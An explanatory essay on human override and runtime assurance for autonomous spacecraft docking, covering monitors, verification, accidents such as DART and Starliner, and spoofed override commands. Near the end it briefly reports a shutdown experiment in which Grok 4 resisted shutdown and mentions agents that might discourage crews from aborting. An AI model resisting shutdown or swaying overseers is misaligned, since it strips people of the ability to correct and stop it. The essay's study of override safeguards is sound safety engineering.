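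This speed would suit a display that shows the crew whether an abort would still work. But 99.2% of 500 means four failures, and if the network's estimate is wrong near the edge of the safe set, the display could show "abort available" when it is too late. An engineer could use the estimate to decide where to look, then prove separately that the retreat is safe in the region the craft will fly through.

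## When the human command is itself unsafe

A cosmonaut who takes over in time can still fly the craft into the station. Obedience, as defined earlier, only gives the cosmonaut authority, and safety after override only means that they can avoid a collision. Neither property restricts what they do next. To guarantee more, a designer has to choose between carrying out every command and preventing every collision.

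### Why full obedience and guaranteed safety conflict

The misaligned craft from the earlier braking example must stop before contact. It is closing at 0.2 m/s, and its thrusters can speed it up or slow it down by 0.01 m/s². At 2.5 m from contact it is still in the safe set, because braking takes 2 m. If the person now pushes the joystick forward for five seconds, the craft reaches 0.25 m/s at a distance of 1.4 m. It then needs 3.1 m to stop, so a collision is certain.

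The conflict comes from four premises that cannot all be true:

1. Full obedience: the thrusters carry out every command from a person who has authority.
2. Guaranteed safety: no run ends in a collision, whatever the person does.
3. Dangerous commands exist: in some reachable state, a command takes the craft out of the safe set.
4. The operator is free: the person may give that command in that state.

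If some commands are dangerous and the operator is free to issue any command, some run contains a dangerous one. Under full obedience, the thrusters carry it out. Once the craft has left the safe set, nobody can guarantee that it will avoid a collision.

A designer can give up any of the four. Filtering the operator's commands means giving up full obedience, and promising safety only to operators who fly well means giving up the guarantee. The designers of Europe's ATV removed the dangerous commands, so its crew could stop the ship or send it away but could not steer it. The proof succeeds if we assume that a trained operator would never push forward at 2.5 m, but that assumption doesn't prevent an operator from doing so.

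The earlier obedience formula, G(press → F≤k human), does not show the conflict, because a craft could satisfy it by giving the person authority and then ignoring the joystick. Full obedience needs a stronger formula, G((human ∧ command = u) → thrust = u), for every command u.

### Replacing a dangerous command

Runtime assurance gives up full obedience. It places a monitor between the controls and the thrusters, and at every control step the monitor does the following:

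1. It reads the craft's position and speed and the proposed command.
2. It predicts where the command would take the craft.
3. It compares the predicted state with the safe set.
4. It passes the command on if the predicted state is safe. Otherwise it substitutes a backup command that engineers have verified in advance.

Suppose the same craft is 5 m from contact, the control step is five seconds, and the person pushes forward twice.

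| | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.0 m | 0.20 m/s | 2.0 m |
| After the first push | 3.9 m | 0.25 m/s | 3.1 m |
| Predicted after a second push | 2.5 m | 0.30 m/s | 4.5 m |

The monitor allows the first push and blocks the second. If the backup is full braking, the craft stops about 0.75 m short of contact.

This is a switching filter, one of two kinds that Hobbs and colleagues describe. The other kind, an optimisation filter, selects the safe command closest to the person's. Here even coasting for five seconds would leave the craft moving too fast, so the filter would brake at a little over a third of full power. The person keeps more control, but the craft stays at the edge of the safe set, where a small error in measured speed could cause a collision.

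Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, treat a human operator as a controller whose performance nobody can verify in advance. Their monitor lets the operator leave the region where the backup controller works, as long as the next few commands lead back to it. The monitor simulates those commands at each step. If they lead back, it applies the first one and stores the rest as an escape route. If not, it follows the route stored one step earlier and then switches to the backup. Abate and colleagues prove that a system starting inside the region never breaks its safety rule.

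This method was tested on a one-tenth-scale model car that a person drove with a game controller. The rule, taken from the film *Back to the Future*, required the car to be going faster than 2 m/s when it passed a clock tower 2.54 m from the start. The backup was to brake to a stop before the tower. The driver began with commands that would take the car past the tower fast enough, so the monitor let it leave the region where the backup worked. When the driver then gave commands that might have taken it past too slowly, the monitor replaced them with the stored sequence, and the car passed at the required speed.

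The formula for this rule, like the co-pilot's, uses "until" where it needs W ("weak until"), so a car that the backup had stopped would violate it. The error matters because this kind of monitor can only prevent bad events, such as a collision, and can't make a craft dock.

Two features of the test would cause problems in docking. The driver's commands were delayed by 250 milliseconds so that the monitor had a short sequence to examine. This would add to the existing delay in Progress's remote controls. In the basic version, the backup also keeps control permanently after one dangerous command, which violates persistence. Abate and colleagues mention an alternative that returns control to the operator once the system is back inside the region. This is better for docking because the monitor would still catch the next mistake.

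### Three ways to settle a disagreement

When the person and the monitor disagree, a designer can let either one prevail, or let the person switch the monitor off.

| Design | What a verifier can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person always prevails | The thrusters carry out every command | One mistake at the joystick can cause a collision |
| The monitor always prevails | No command takes the craft out of the safe set, if the sensors and the model are right | Nobody can correct the monitor when they are wrong |
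| The person can switch the monitor off by a separate act | The craft is safe until somebody switches the monitor off, and fully obedient afterwards | The person may do so by mistake or too late, or forget to switch it on again |

The choice between following the human and following the monitor should depend on which has better information. A crew member who can see the station through a window may notice that a sensor is wrong, but someone on the ground who sees only the monitor's data has little reason to overrule the monitor.

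A switch for the monitor suits the crew member at the window, but using it must differ from anything the person does while flying. If pushing the joystick harder disabled the monitor, a frightened operator would disable it just when they needed it. The switch must also be quick to use, because a craft 2.5 m away and closing at 0.2 m/s makes contact in 12.5 seconds. The proof by Abate and colleagues assumes that the system starts inside the region where the backup works, so a monitor switched back on outside that region may have no safe command to substitute.

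STARS, the US Air Force Research Laboratory satellite programme that Hobbs and colleagues describe, has elements of all three designs. Its filter treats every controller alike, whether a neural network or a person. The supervisor can change the filter's limits, rank them, or switch them off one at a time. A supervisor who has to point a sensor near the Sun can therefore relax the limit on doing so and keep the one on distance from other craft.

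Hobbs and colleagues note that the filter could also check the supervisor's scripted commands, but it does not have to. The filter can override the supervisor only if the script passes through it instead of going straight to the thrusters. The console button could look the same in both cases, so a verifier has to trace the command's path.

The programme began with docking. Its researchers trained neural networks to dock in the orbital plane, in three dimensions, and with a craft that could thrust in only one direction and had to turn using a spinning wheel. With partners at Stanford, they proved that one network for in-plane docking always docks eventually, and never too fast, from any starting point in a bounded region. Hobbs and colleagues say that such proofs still work only for small, simple systems, which is a reason to use a filter for larger or more complex ones.

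The team later built filters for an inspection mission, covering 14 limits, including passive safety and limits on separation, speed, temperature and battery charge. Most versions of the filter ran in under 2 milliseconds on processors like those used on satellites, so computing time need not delay the person's commands much. In a separate laboratory test, people used a joystick to turn a platform that imitates a satellite, and the filter kept its sensor from pointing into a forbidden cone.

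These results concern the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues left tests of the interface with experienced spacecraft operators for later. The programme therefore has no findings yet on whether supervisors would relax the right limits at the right time. It is also unclear whether people would come to rely on the filter in risky situations, as the programme's learned agents did. The interface includes a timeline of when and why the filter intervened, which might help supervisors notice that they are relying on it.

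### Should a craft always obey "stop"?

One compromise is to filter steering commands but always obey "stop". A person may want to stop for a reason that no sensor can detect, and a needless stop usually causes only a delay. The inspection robot described earlier could work this way, because it is safe once its wheels stop turning.

The compromise fails when stopping is dangerous. Once the model car was going fast near the tower, braking could have made it pass the tower too slowly. If a spacecraft is 10 m from its target and closing at 0.05 m/s, cutting its thrusters will let it drift into the target. In such cases "stop" is also a dangerous command, and the four premises conflict as before.

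A better rule lets the person decide that the approach must end and the system choose how. The craft would always obey that decision, but it could hold, coast or retreat, whichever engineers have verified for its current state. The designer must then keep the craft out of states from which none of these manoeuvres works, usually by limiting its speed. A failure during the approach can still put the craft in such a state, and finishing the docking may then be the safest option left.

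### Too little human control, and too much

On 26 August 1974, an automatic radio system called Igla failed to dock Soyuz 15 with the Soviet station Salyut 3, and the crew had no manual backup. This is an argument for giving crews manual control, but it does not show that this crew would have docked by hand. When Soyuz 23 failed to dock two years later, it did not have enough fuel left for a manual attempt. A manual mode helps only if the automatic system leaves enough fuel to use it, so a proof that the mode is available should account for the remaining fuel.

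On 25 June 1997, the cargo ship Progress M-34 collided with the Mir space station during a test of manual docking. Vasily Tsibliyev, the station's commander, was steering the ship by remote control. Its radar was off, so he had to judge distance and speed largely from a camera picture in which the station was hard to make out against the Earth. The ship came in too fast and hit a solar panel and the Spektr module. The module began to leak air, and the crew had to seal it off.

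This kind of accident can happen when a person can always override the craft. A monitor that limited the closing speed might have prevented the collision, but it would have needed distance and speed measurements, and the radar that normally provides them was switched off for the test. The collision is therefore as much a reason to provide better information as to limit human authority. Tsibliyev also did not choose the test conditions, so "human error" here includes the decisions of the people who planned the test.

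### A monitor that shared the fault

In April 2005, NASA launched DART, a spacecraft meant to approach a small satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. DART could not receive commands, which its designers thought fitting for a demonstration of autonomy. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, ground operators noticed problems with its navigation and then saw it using far too much propellant, but they could do nothing. Less than 11 hours into the mission, DART hit the satellite, though nobody knew it at the time.

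DART's collision-avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact but failed because it used the same navigation data as the guidance system. At impact, DART was closing at 1.5 m/s, while its software calculated that it was 130 m away and retreating at 0.3 m/s. A runtime monitor using that data would have approved almost any command. The ATV had a separate ABORT system with its own sensors to guard against this kind of shared fault.

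The data were wrong partly because a GPS receiver misreported DART's speed by about 0.6 m/s. The software was required to handle errors of up to 2 m/s, but it could not handle even this smaller one. Simulations before launch did not expose the weakness because they modeled the receiver's speed measurements as perfect. The team knew about the receiver's fault but never installed the correction.

DART makes a good case for an override from the ground. The propellant readings alone gave the operators a reason to end the approach, even if they did not foresee the collision. The departure manoeuvre DART later made on its own went as planned, so a command to start it earlier might have worked. But the operators might not have sent that command, because they would have had to give up the main part of a 110-million-dollar mission on evidence that suggested only that the mission would end early.

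### Starliner, where aborting could have been worse

Boeing's Starliner capsule usually flies itself. On its first crewed flight, in June 2024, the crew flew it by hand for about an hour on the day it docked with the ISS. Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) presents this as a successful trial. It reports that the commander, Butch Wilmore, was tempted to rate the handling a "one", which he had never done before. The journalist Eric Berger, who interviewed Wilmore the next year, writes that Wilmore had to take manual control as thrusters failed, and quotes the words "a very precarious situation". Both accounts can be true, because a craft can handle well and still be close to losing control.

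During the approach, fault-detection software disabled five thrusters. The capsule could no longer move forward and had less control over where it pointed. Wilmore said that such failures would normally have forced the crew to abort but that NASA waived the flight rules, according to Fox News' *America is lucky to have these two*. Troubleshooting then restored four of the five thrusters, and Starliner docked.

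NASA's investigators approved of the decision to continue. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, they concluded that backing off for another attempt, or returning to Earth at once, could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew at greater risk. A monitor that enforced the usual flight rules and could not be overruled would have triggered an abort. The proofs of active safety described earlier do not settle such a case either, because they cover a set number of thruster failures. Several thrusters failing for the same reason can exceed that number, and a retreat would put more strain on the rest.

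The investigators also found that the manual flying did not specifically contribute to the shutdowns, as quoted in SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). The most probable causes were propellant turning to vapour and deformed valve parts restricting its flow, with the guidance software's firing commands adding to the strain.

Starliner supports a design in which people can set aside an automatic abort rule, but it does not show that they usually should. Being free to accept a risk helped the crew in orbit, but NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the outcome could have been very different if the thrusters had not recovered. The same freedom had also helped put the crew in danger. Before the launch, NASA accepted the risk of thruster problems without resolving doubts about overheating, and the investigators concluded that this misrepresented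 how serious the risk was.

NASA classed the flight as a "Type A" mishap, its most serious category, because the craft had lost manoeuvrability near the station. The agency's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, says that "we almost did have a really terrible day" in Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). Astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

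These five flights involved several kinds of craft and fault, and they are too few to show how often a design fails or whether another would have done better. But a single accident can disprove a claim that a design is always safe, and three of these flights count against giving either the human or the automation final authority in every situation. DART needed a person who could step in, Progress M-34 needed a check on the person flying it, and Starliner needed people who could set a rule aside.

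### Commands from the wrong person

So far "the person" has meant someone entitled to give the command. But a spacecraft receives only a signal, and an attacker who can imitate that signal gains whatever power the override gives the crew. That power increases with how completely the spacecraft obeys.

*Security-Minded Verification of Space Systems*, by Maple, Bradbury and colleagues, proposes combining formal verification with threat modelling, in which engineers list who might attack a system, how they might do it and how much harm would follow. The engineers express these threats as formulas, which the verifier checks along with the ordinary requirements. If a formula fails, or the remaining risk is too high, they change the design and start again.

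Maple and colleagues give the example of a chaser that docks with another satellite to resupply it, with no person involved. An attacker who controls the target could keep turning it until the chaser runs out of fuel, or lure the chaser out of its orbit by moving the target away. They argue that their requirements should hold if the target cooperates but fail if it is hostile. They suggest that the chaser should recognise a misbehaving target and abort, and that the requirement "the craft eventually dock" should become "the craft eventually dock if possible".

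The docking example does not cover false override commands, but the method could. Two of the example's formulas would have to change first. One requires that the distance between the craft never increase, so any retreat would violate it. The other is meant to keep the chaser near its intended orbit after a successful or aborted docking, but it covers only docking, so the chaser could satisfy it and still end up anywhere after an abort.

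A verifier could then add the requirement that the craft act on an override only if it comes from an authorised person: G(obey → authorised). The craft needs a way to check this, such as a digital signature on each command. Each command should also carry a sequence number or timestamp so that the craft can reject copies of old commands. The same precaution keeps a late approval from releasing the wrong action.

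Strict checks make the override less available, because a craft that rejects every doubtful signal may reject a real abort sent over a poor link. The strictness should therefore depend on how much harm a false command could do. A false abort usually wastes one docking attempt, so a light check may be enough if the craft can abort safely from its position. A command to switch off the monitor should get the strictest check, perhaps requiring two people to agree, because it removes the protection against every later command.

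A signature doesn't protect against an authorised person who means harm. Maple and colleagues include such insiders among their likely attackers, and in their illustration they rate an insider attack as more likely than one by a competitor but less likely than one by a hostile state. A monitor that checks every command limits what an insider or someone with a stolen password can do. This is a good reason to let the monitor overrule commands sent by radio, and to keep the switch that disables the monitor on board, where the crew can see who is using it.

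## What a proof covers and what it leaves to testing

An engineer who reports that a docking craft always aborts safely is making three claims at once:

- Decision: the agent retreats whenever it believes that somebody has commanded an abort, and it never chooses an action that it believes to be unsafe.
- Belief: what the agent believes about the button, the station and its own position is true.
- Effect: the agent's commands do what it expects them to do.

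Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. DART hit its target because of a false belief about its own position. Starliner's thrusters failed, which was a failure of effect. The docking program that ignores a button press when a phase ends in the same step makes a wrong decision. Model checkers are best at finding wrong decisions, and it is easy to mistake a proof about decisions for a proof of all three claims.

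### Checking the program that decides

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) deliberately prove only the decision claim. They replace the usual safety property, G ¬bad (nothing bad ever happens), with G B ¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening). Checking this formula does not require a model of the outside world, but an agent with faulty sensors could satisfy it right up to a collision.

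The method has four steps:

1. The team reads the code that turns sensor data into beliefs, such as "the x thruster is broken", and lists the beliefs it can produce. They also list the messages that other agents can send.
2. They run the agent's actual program inside a model checker. Each time the agent acts, the checker supplies one combination of beliefs and messages, and later goes back to try the others.
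3. The checker tests the formula on every run, including runs in which the sensor readings make no physical sense.
4. Where a property depends on the outside world, the team writes the assumption into the formula, for example "every plan the agent carries out succeeds".

The method treats reasoning as instantaneous, so the inputs change only when the agent acts. It could therefore miss a fault that appears only when an abort command arrives while the agent is still choosing its next action.

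The main example is software that flies satellites in formation in low Earth orbit. Each satellite has thrusters along three axes, with two fuel lines per axis, and its agent switches to the other line if one bursts.

| What the checker proved | Assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its place | Plans arrive and work; no thruster fails | 33 | 10 s |
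| The same | Plans arrive and work; only the x thruster can fail, and changing its fuel line repairs it | 2,890 | 7 min |
| The satellite eventually believes that it is holding its place or that a thruster is broken | Planning succeeds; any thruster can fail | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
| The lead agent eventually believes that four satellites have formed a line | All four respond | 1,381 | 18 min |
| After a square formation, the lead agent eventually believes they have formed a line | All four respond | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |

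The team had already tested the software in a laboratory and in simulations that used a program called a "gremlin" to break parts. The model checker still found situations for which the agent had no plan. In one, the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre when it detected that a thruster had just broken. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired showed a fault again. Both matter for override, because an abort often follows a fault, and one fault may lead to others.

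Dennis and colleagues describe the method as very slow. The number of input combinations grows so quickly that they chose by hand which inputs to include. The second check became too large to finish in a reasonable time when they also let the y and z thrusters fail. They also left out corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents. So "every possible input" means every combination of the inputs on a short list. The list is published with the results, so readers can see what was left out.

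### From a button press to a moving craft

An abort passes through the crew's panel and the radio link, then the agent, then the thrusters. Each stage needs its own formula:

- G(press → F≤a B abort): the agent believes the crew has commanded an abort within a seconds of the press.
- G(B abort → F≤b retreat_command): the agent orders a retreat within b seconds of forming that belief.
- G(retreat_command → F≤c retreating): the craft is retreating within c seconds of the order.

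Together they guarantee that the craft is retreating within a + b + c seconds of the press. If the link takes up to one second, the agent one second and the thrusters three, the total is five seconds. A craft closing at 0.2 m/s covers at most a metre in that time.

Proving the second formula alone does not protect a crew whose radio link is broken, because the press never becomes a belief.

The combined guarantee includes a deadline only if each of the three formulas does. The property language that Dennis and colleagues use has no clock and no "next" operator, so it can express only that the agent eventually orders a retreat. The combined proof would then show only that the craft eventually retreats, however fast the radio and thrusters are.

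Joining proofs in this way is called assume-guarantee reasoning. The proof for each component assumes something about the others, and somebody has to show separately that the assumption holds. Dennis and colleagues demonstrate it with two robots at a collapsed building, one that searches for a trapped person and one that lifts the rubble. They checked each robot alone, then used a logic prover to combine the results into a proof that whenever the searcher believes it has found somebody, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free. This conclusion follows only if every message between the robots arrives. A related proof, that the searcher actually finds the person, fails unless the person stays in one place.

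The same reasoning can connect an agent to the physics of its vehicle. Other researchers had proved with the theorem prover KeYmaera that a car avoids the one ahead if it follows a rule that allows it to accelerate only at a safe distance. Dennis and colleagues then proved that their cruise-control agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. The agent therefore follows the rule if this belief is correct. A docking team could similarly prove that the craft can drift safely from anywhere in its corridor and that the agent continues the approach only while it believes the craft is in the corridor.

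No one can guarantee that every radio message will arrive, so it is better to design the craft so that an abort does not depend on receiving one. Farrell and colleagues' workshop report, which described DAISY, also includes a drone for inspecting underground mines that is meant to retrace its path and land by itself after a failure such as losing its signal. A docking craft that retreats when its link drops needs only to detect the loss in time. Engineers can check this more easily than message delivery because it depends on equipment aboard the craft.

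### An override outside the model

A verification study can also leave the override out of what it checks. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked an agent that flies a simulated aircraft from one airport to another. They wrote 23 properties based on the UK's Rules of the Air, interviews about what makes a competent pilot, and the needs of the software. They assume at the start that a remote pilot can take control at any point through a "pilot override", but the override appears in none of the 23 properties.

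The agent polls seven subsystems in turn for information, including air traffic control, the fuel gauge and a sensor that detects other aircraft. None of them reports that a pilot has taken over, so the check cannot show how the agent behaves when that happens.

Some of the properties might have to change if the model included a pilot. One requires the agent to keep the goal of completing its mission until it believes the mission is complete. Webster and colleagues note that this does not let the agent give up. If a pilot took over to cancel the flight, the goal would stay active, and the agent might resume the mission when it got control back. Another property requires the agent to eventually begin an avoidance manoeuvre after it detects an aircraft on a collision course. The agent would do this even if the pilot were already steering away. A switch that the model does not contain would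 determine whether the agent's commands reached the controls.

The study found a fault that simulated flights had missed because the simulated aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in the flight but deleted only two of them afterwards, so it could later rely on an old reading and approve a route the aircraft didn't have enough fuel to fly. After the team corrected the program, the check took almost two hours and covered 365 states.

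The team also used a flight simulator to test the assumptions behind a proof. One rule requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart. The closest approach to an oncoming aircraft was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in the simulator. The model let the aircraft change direction instantly. With a realistic turning rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the model's figure fell to 929 feet. The rule held in all three cases, but an abort with a smaller margin could have met the rule in the model and broken it in flight.

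However, a more realistic model can cover fewer situations. If the only input is "aircraft ahead" or "no aircraft ahead", the checker tries both at every opportunity. Once the model includes positions and speeds, the checker follows only the encounters someone has set up. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

### Watching the assumptions during flight

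Engineers can use a runtime monitor to check an assumption they cannot prove in advance. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching such monitors to an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Engineers label each claim with the assumptions behind it. If a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, the claim counts as open again until someone supplies new evidence.

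In docking, the claim that a craft retreats within five seconds of a button press might assume a radio delay of at most one second. A monitor could measure the delay throughout the approach, and the craft could hold its position if the delay grew. Abeywickrama and colleagues built software that updates the written argument whenever certain formulas or their results change. They leave the runtime monitors to future work.

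The example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store also shows why a reader should look at the formulas. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. In both cases the controller ignores the operator's commands, to prevent unsafe overrides, and one of the formulas requires that no operator command ever gets through. A successful check therefore establishes that human override is unavailable. If a radiation sensor stuck at a high reading, the robot would stop and the operator could not drive it away.

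Another of the robot's formulas is weaker than its description. It is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot slow down. As written, it requires only that at some moment in each mission the radiation is at warning level while the robot is in its slow mode. The robot could ignore every other warning and still satisfy the formula.

### Twenty requirements for grasping debris

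*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) combines proofs, monitors and physical tests on one system. A service craft uses a camera to choose where to grip the nozzle of a spent rocket motor, closes its gripper there and pulls the motor closer. No person takes part, but the final metre resembles a docking, and an abort would be subject to the same gaps between software and hardware.

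The team wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English that FRET, a NASA tool, translates into temporal logic. They used Dafny, the language in which the Safe-ROS stop program was also verified, to prove the requirements for processing the camera image and choosing the grip. These proofs cover a Dafny version of the original Python program, with simplified replacements for some library functions, whereas Dennis and colleagues checked the agent's own code.

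The proofs assume that the camera's image, a set of points in space, is not empty. One of the team's eight runtime monitors checks this assumption. The others check, for example, the force of the grip and whether the gripper closes in the chosen place.

A monitor checks only what has happened so far, so some of its verdicts are provisional. As long as the image has never been empty, the monitor reports that the requirement holds for now. Once an empty image appears, the monitor reports a violation, and that verdict is final. The monitor cannot prove a violation of the override formula G(press → F human) during the flight, however long the delay, because authority might still pass to the person at the next step. If the formula contains a deadline, the monitor can report a failure as soon as the deadline passes without a handover.

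Farrell and colleagues tested the monitors with one deliberate fault. They reduced the gripper's force from the required 180 newtons to 40, and the target slipped out during the pull. Two monitors detected the fault, but they were reading log files after the event, so they could not have prevented the slip. A single fault is also little evidence of how many others the monitors would catch.

The monitors were more revealing when nobody had introduced a fault. Two requirements that held in simulation failed on the laboratory robots:

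| Requirement | In simulation | On the real robots | Revised requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the target 0.3 to 0.5 m | Met | The arm's safety mode allowed only a shorter pull | 0.2 to 0.5 m |
| Grip with a force of 180 newtons | Met | The gripper could not always reach 180, its maximum | 100 to 180 newtons |

The team chose the new force range by experiment, so relaxing the requirement was reasonable. Relaxing an abort deadline would need more care. If the thrusters took eight seconds instead of three to start a retreat, engineers would have to recalculate how close and how fast the craft may fly before extending the deadline.

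The team neither proved nor monitored three other requirements. They placed the camera at the required distance by hand and watched the arm to see whether it followed its path. The third requirement is that the target be motionless before contact, and they never set it moving. Real debris may tumble, so a working system would need some way to check for motion.

### When the agent's decisions cannot be listed

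The method of Dennis and colleagues fails at its first step when applied to a language model. The satellite agent received four kinds of belief, each with a few possible values, whereas a language model may receive any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word messages, and the same message can produce different replies. The model also has no stored entry marked "abort" that a formula could refer to.

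Learned agents are often harder to verify than BDI agents but usually cope better with large problems, according to the 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues, and many systems use both. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design in which a BDI agent would make the main decisions and neural networks would do only narrow jobs, such as recognising objects in images. A person could also ask why the agent cannot do something, and the agent would work through its rules without acting. A crew could use such a dry run before an approach to check whether anything would stop the craft from retreating.

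Verifiers can sometimes check a neural network with a narrow task directly. The workshop report describes an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable. Researchers verified parts of its complete control system and the networks that interpret its sonar images. Proofs about image networks typically show that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer. They can't show that the network recognises every pipe, because nobody has a formula for what a pipe looks like on sonar. Even the small learned docking controller described earlier was too difficult for the 2026 tools to verify.

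If the main decisions come from a large network, the verifier can assume that the network may propose any command at any time, and prove properties of the software around it. In the docking model with 40 combinations, this means letting the agent choose any phase. Obedience and persistence still hold, because neither depends on which phase the agent chooses. But the agent can now leave its holding point without the ground's "go", so the surrounding software has to make it wait for one. That software also needs a runtime monitor that keeps the craft slow enough and far enough away for a person to take over.

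| Claim about a craft flown by a learned agent | Evidence available |
|---|---|
| After a press, none of the agent's commands reach the thrusters | Proof, if every command passes through the verified switch |
| A fixed retreat burn takes the craft clear | Proof, if the position and thrust are as assumed |
| The agent understands "back off" as an order to abort | Tests |
| The agent asks for help in time when something unfamiliar happens | Tests |
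| The agent's reports do not discourage the crew from aborting | Tests with people |

A designer can move some claims in this table from testing to proof. If the crew abort with a button wired to the switch, their safety no longer depends on how accurately a language model interprets their commands. The agent's influence on the crew is harder to remove, because someone still has to decide to press the button.

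Tests can put an upper bound on a failure rate, but they can't rule out failure. If n independent trials produce no failures, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, it takes about 300 aborts without a failure to support a rate below 1%, and about 30,000 to support a rate below 1 in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is hard to ensure for a language model. In the shutdown experiment that Thorstad discusses, Grok 4's resistance depended heavily on the wording of its instructions, so a company that tested only one wording would learn little about how the model behaves under another. A proof about the switch holds for every wording and for the next version of the model.

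### Nine levels of readiness

Because no single method covers all three claims, developers usually increase an agent's freedom in stages. A group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office set out nine such stages in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, using a neural network that learns to dock as the example.

| Level | Stage in the docking example |
|---|---|
| 1 | A company proposes a learned controller that gives operators courses of action to choose from |
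| 2 | A prototype docks a highly simplified craft in simulation |
| 3 | The simulation includes rotation, and developers compare runtime assurance designs |
| 4 | Operators watch demonstrations in a detailed simulation and comment on them |
| 5 | Operators work with a prototype on a test craft on the ground |
| 6 | The controller runs on the actual flight hardware, with normal and abnormal inputs |
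| 7 | A real satellite practises in orbit with a target that exists only in a computer on the ground |
| 8 | Two real spacecraft dock, and the chaser asks permission before each phase |
| 9 | The controller has succeeded in several programmes and remains under continuous monitoring |

The level 7 flight uses real thrusters but no real target, so it can show what the controller's commands do but not whether its sensors can track another craft. Level 8 adds a real target. After each docking, the operators send the chaser away and try again from another angle or in different light, conditions that might mislead a camera.

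The permission stage also lets operators judge each decision before the craft acts on it. NASA took a similar approach with AEGIS, software that chooses targets for a Mars rover's instruments. It let AEGIS plan more and more steps of an observation before allowing it to carry one out. In docking, the operators should record every proposal they reject and why, because a rejected proposal reveals a bad decision with little harm done.

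A second scale measures trust by whether people find the system's performance acceptable and understandable, starting with the designer, then testers, individual operators and finally the whole community of operators. The two scales can differ, and high trust in a system with low readiness is overconfidence. Operators who have approved fifty good proposals in a row may not examine the next one.

Giving permission to start a phase does not test whether anyone can stop it halfway. The level 8 example includes no aborts, so a test programme should add them in every phase, some with the radio link switched off. Thirty aborts without a failure would support a failure rate below about 10%, which is weak evidence by itself but useful alongside a proof about the switch.

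The evidence also goes out of date when the controller changes. On a machine-learning readiness scale that the paper summarises, any change developers make in response to monitoring or user feedback sends the system back to level 7. On the docking scale, a retrained network would then have to practise against a simulated target again and get permission before each phase.
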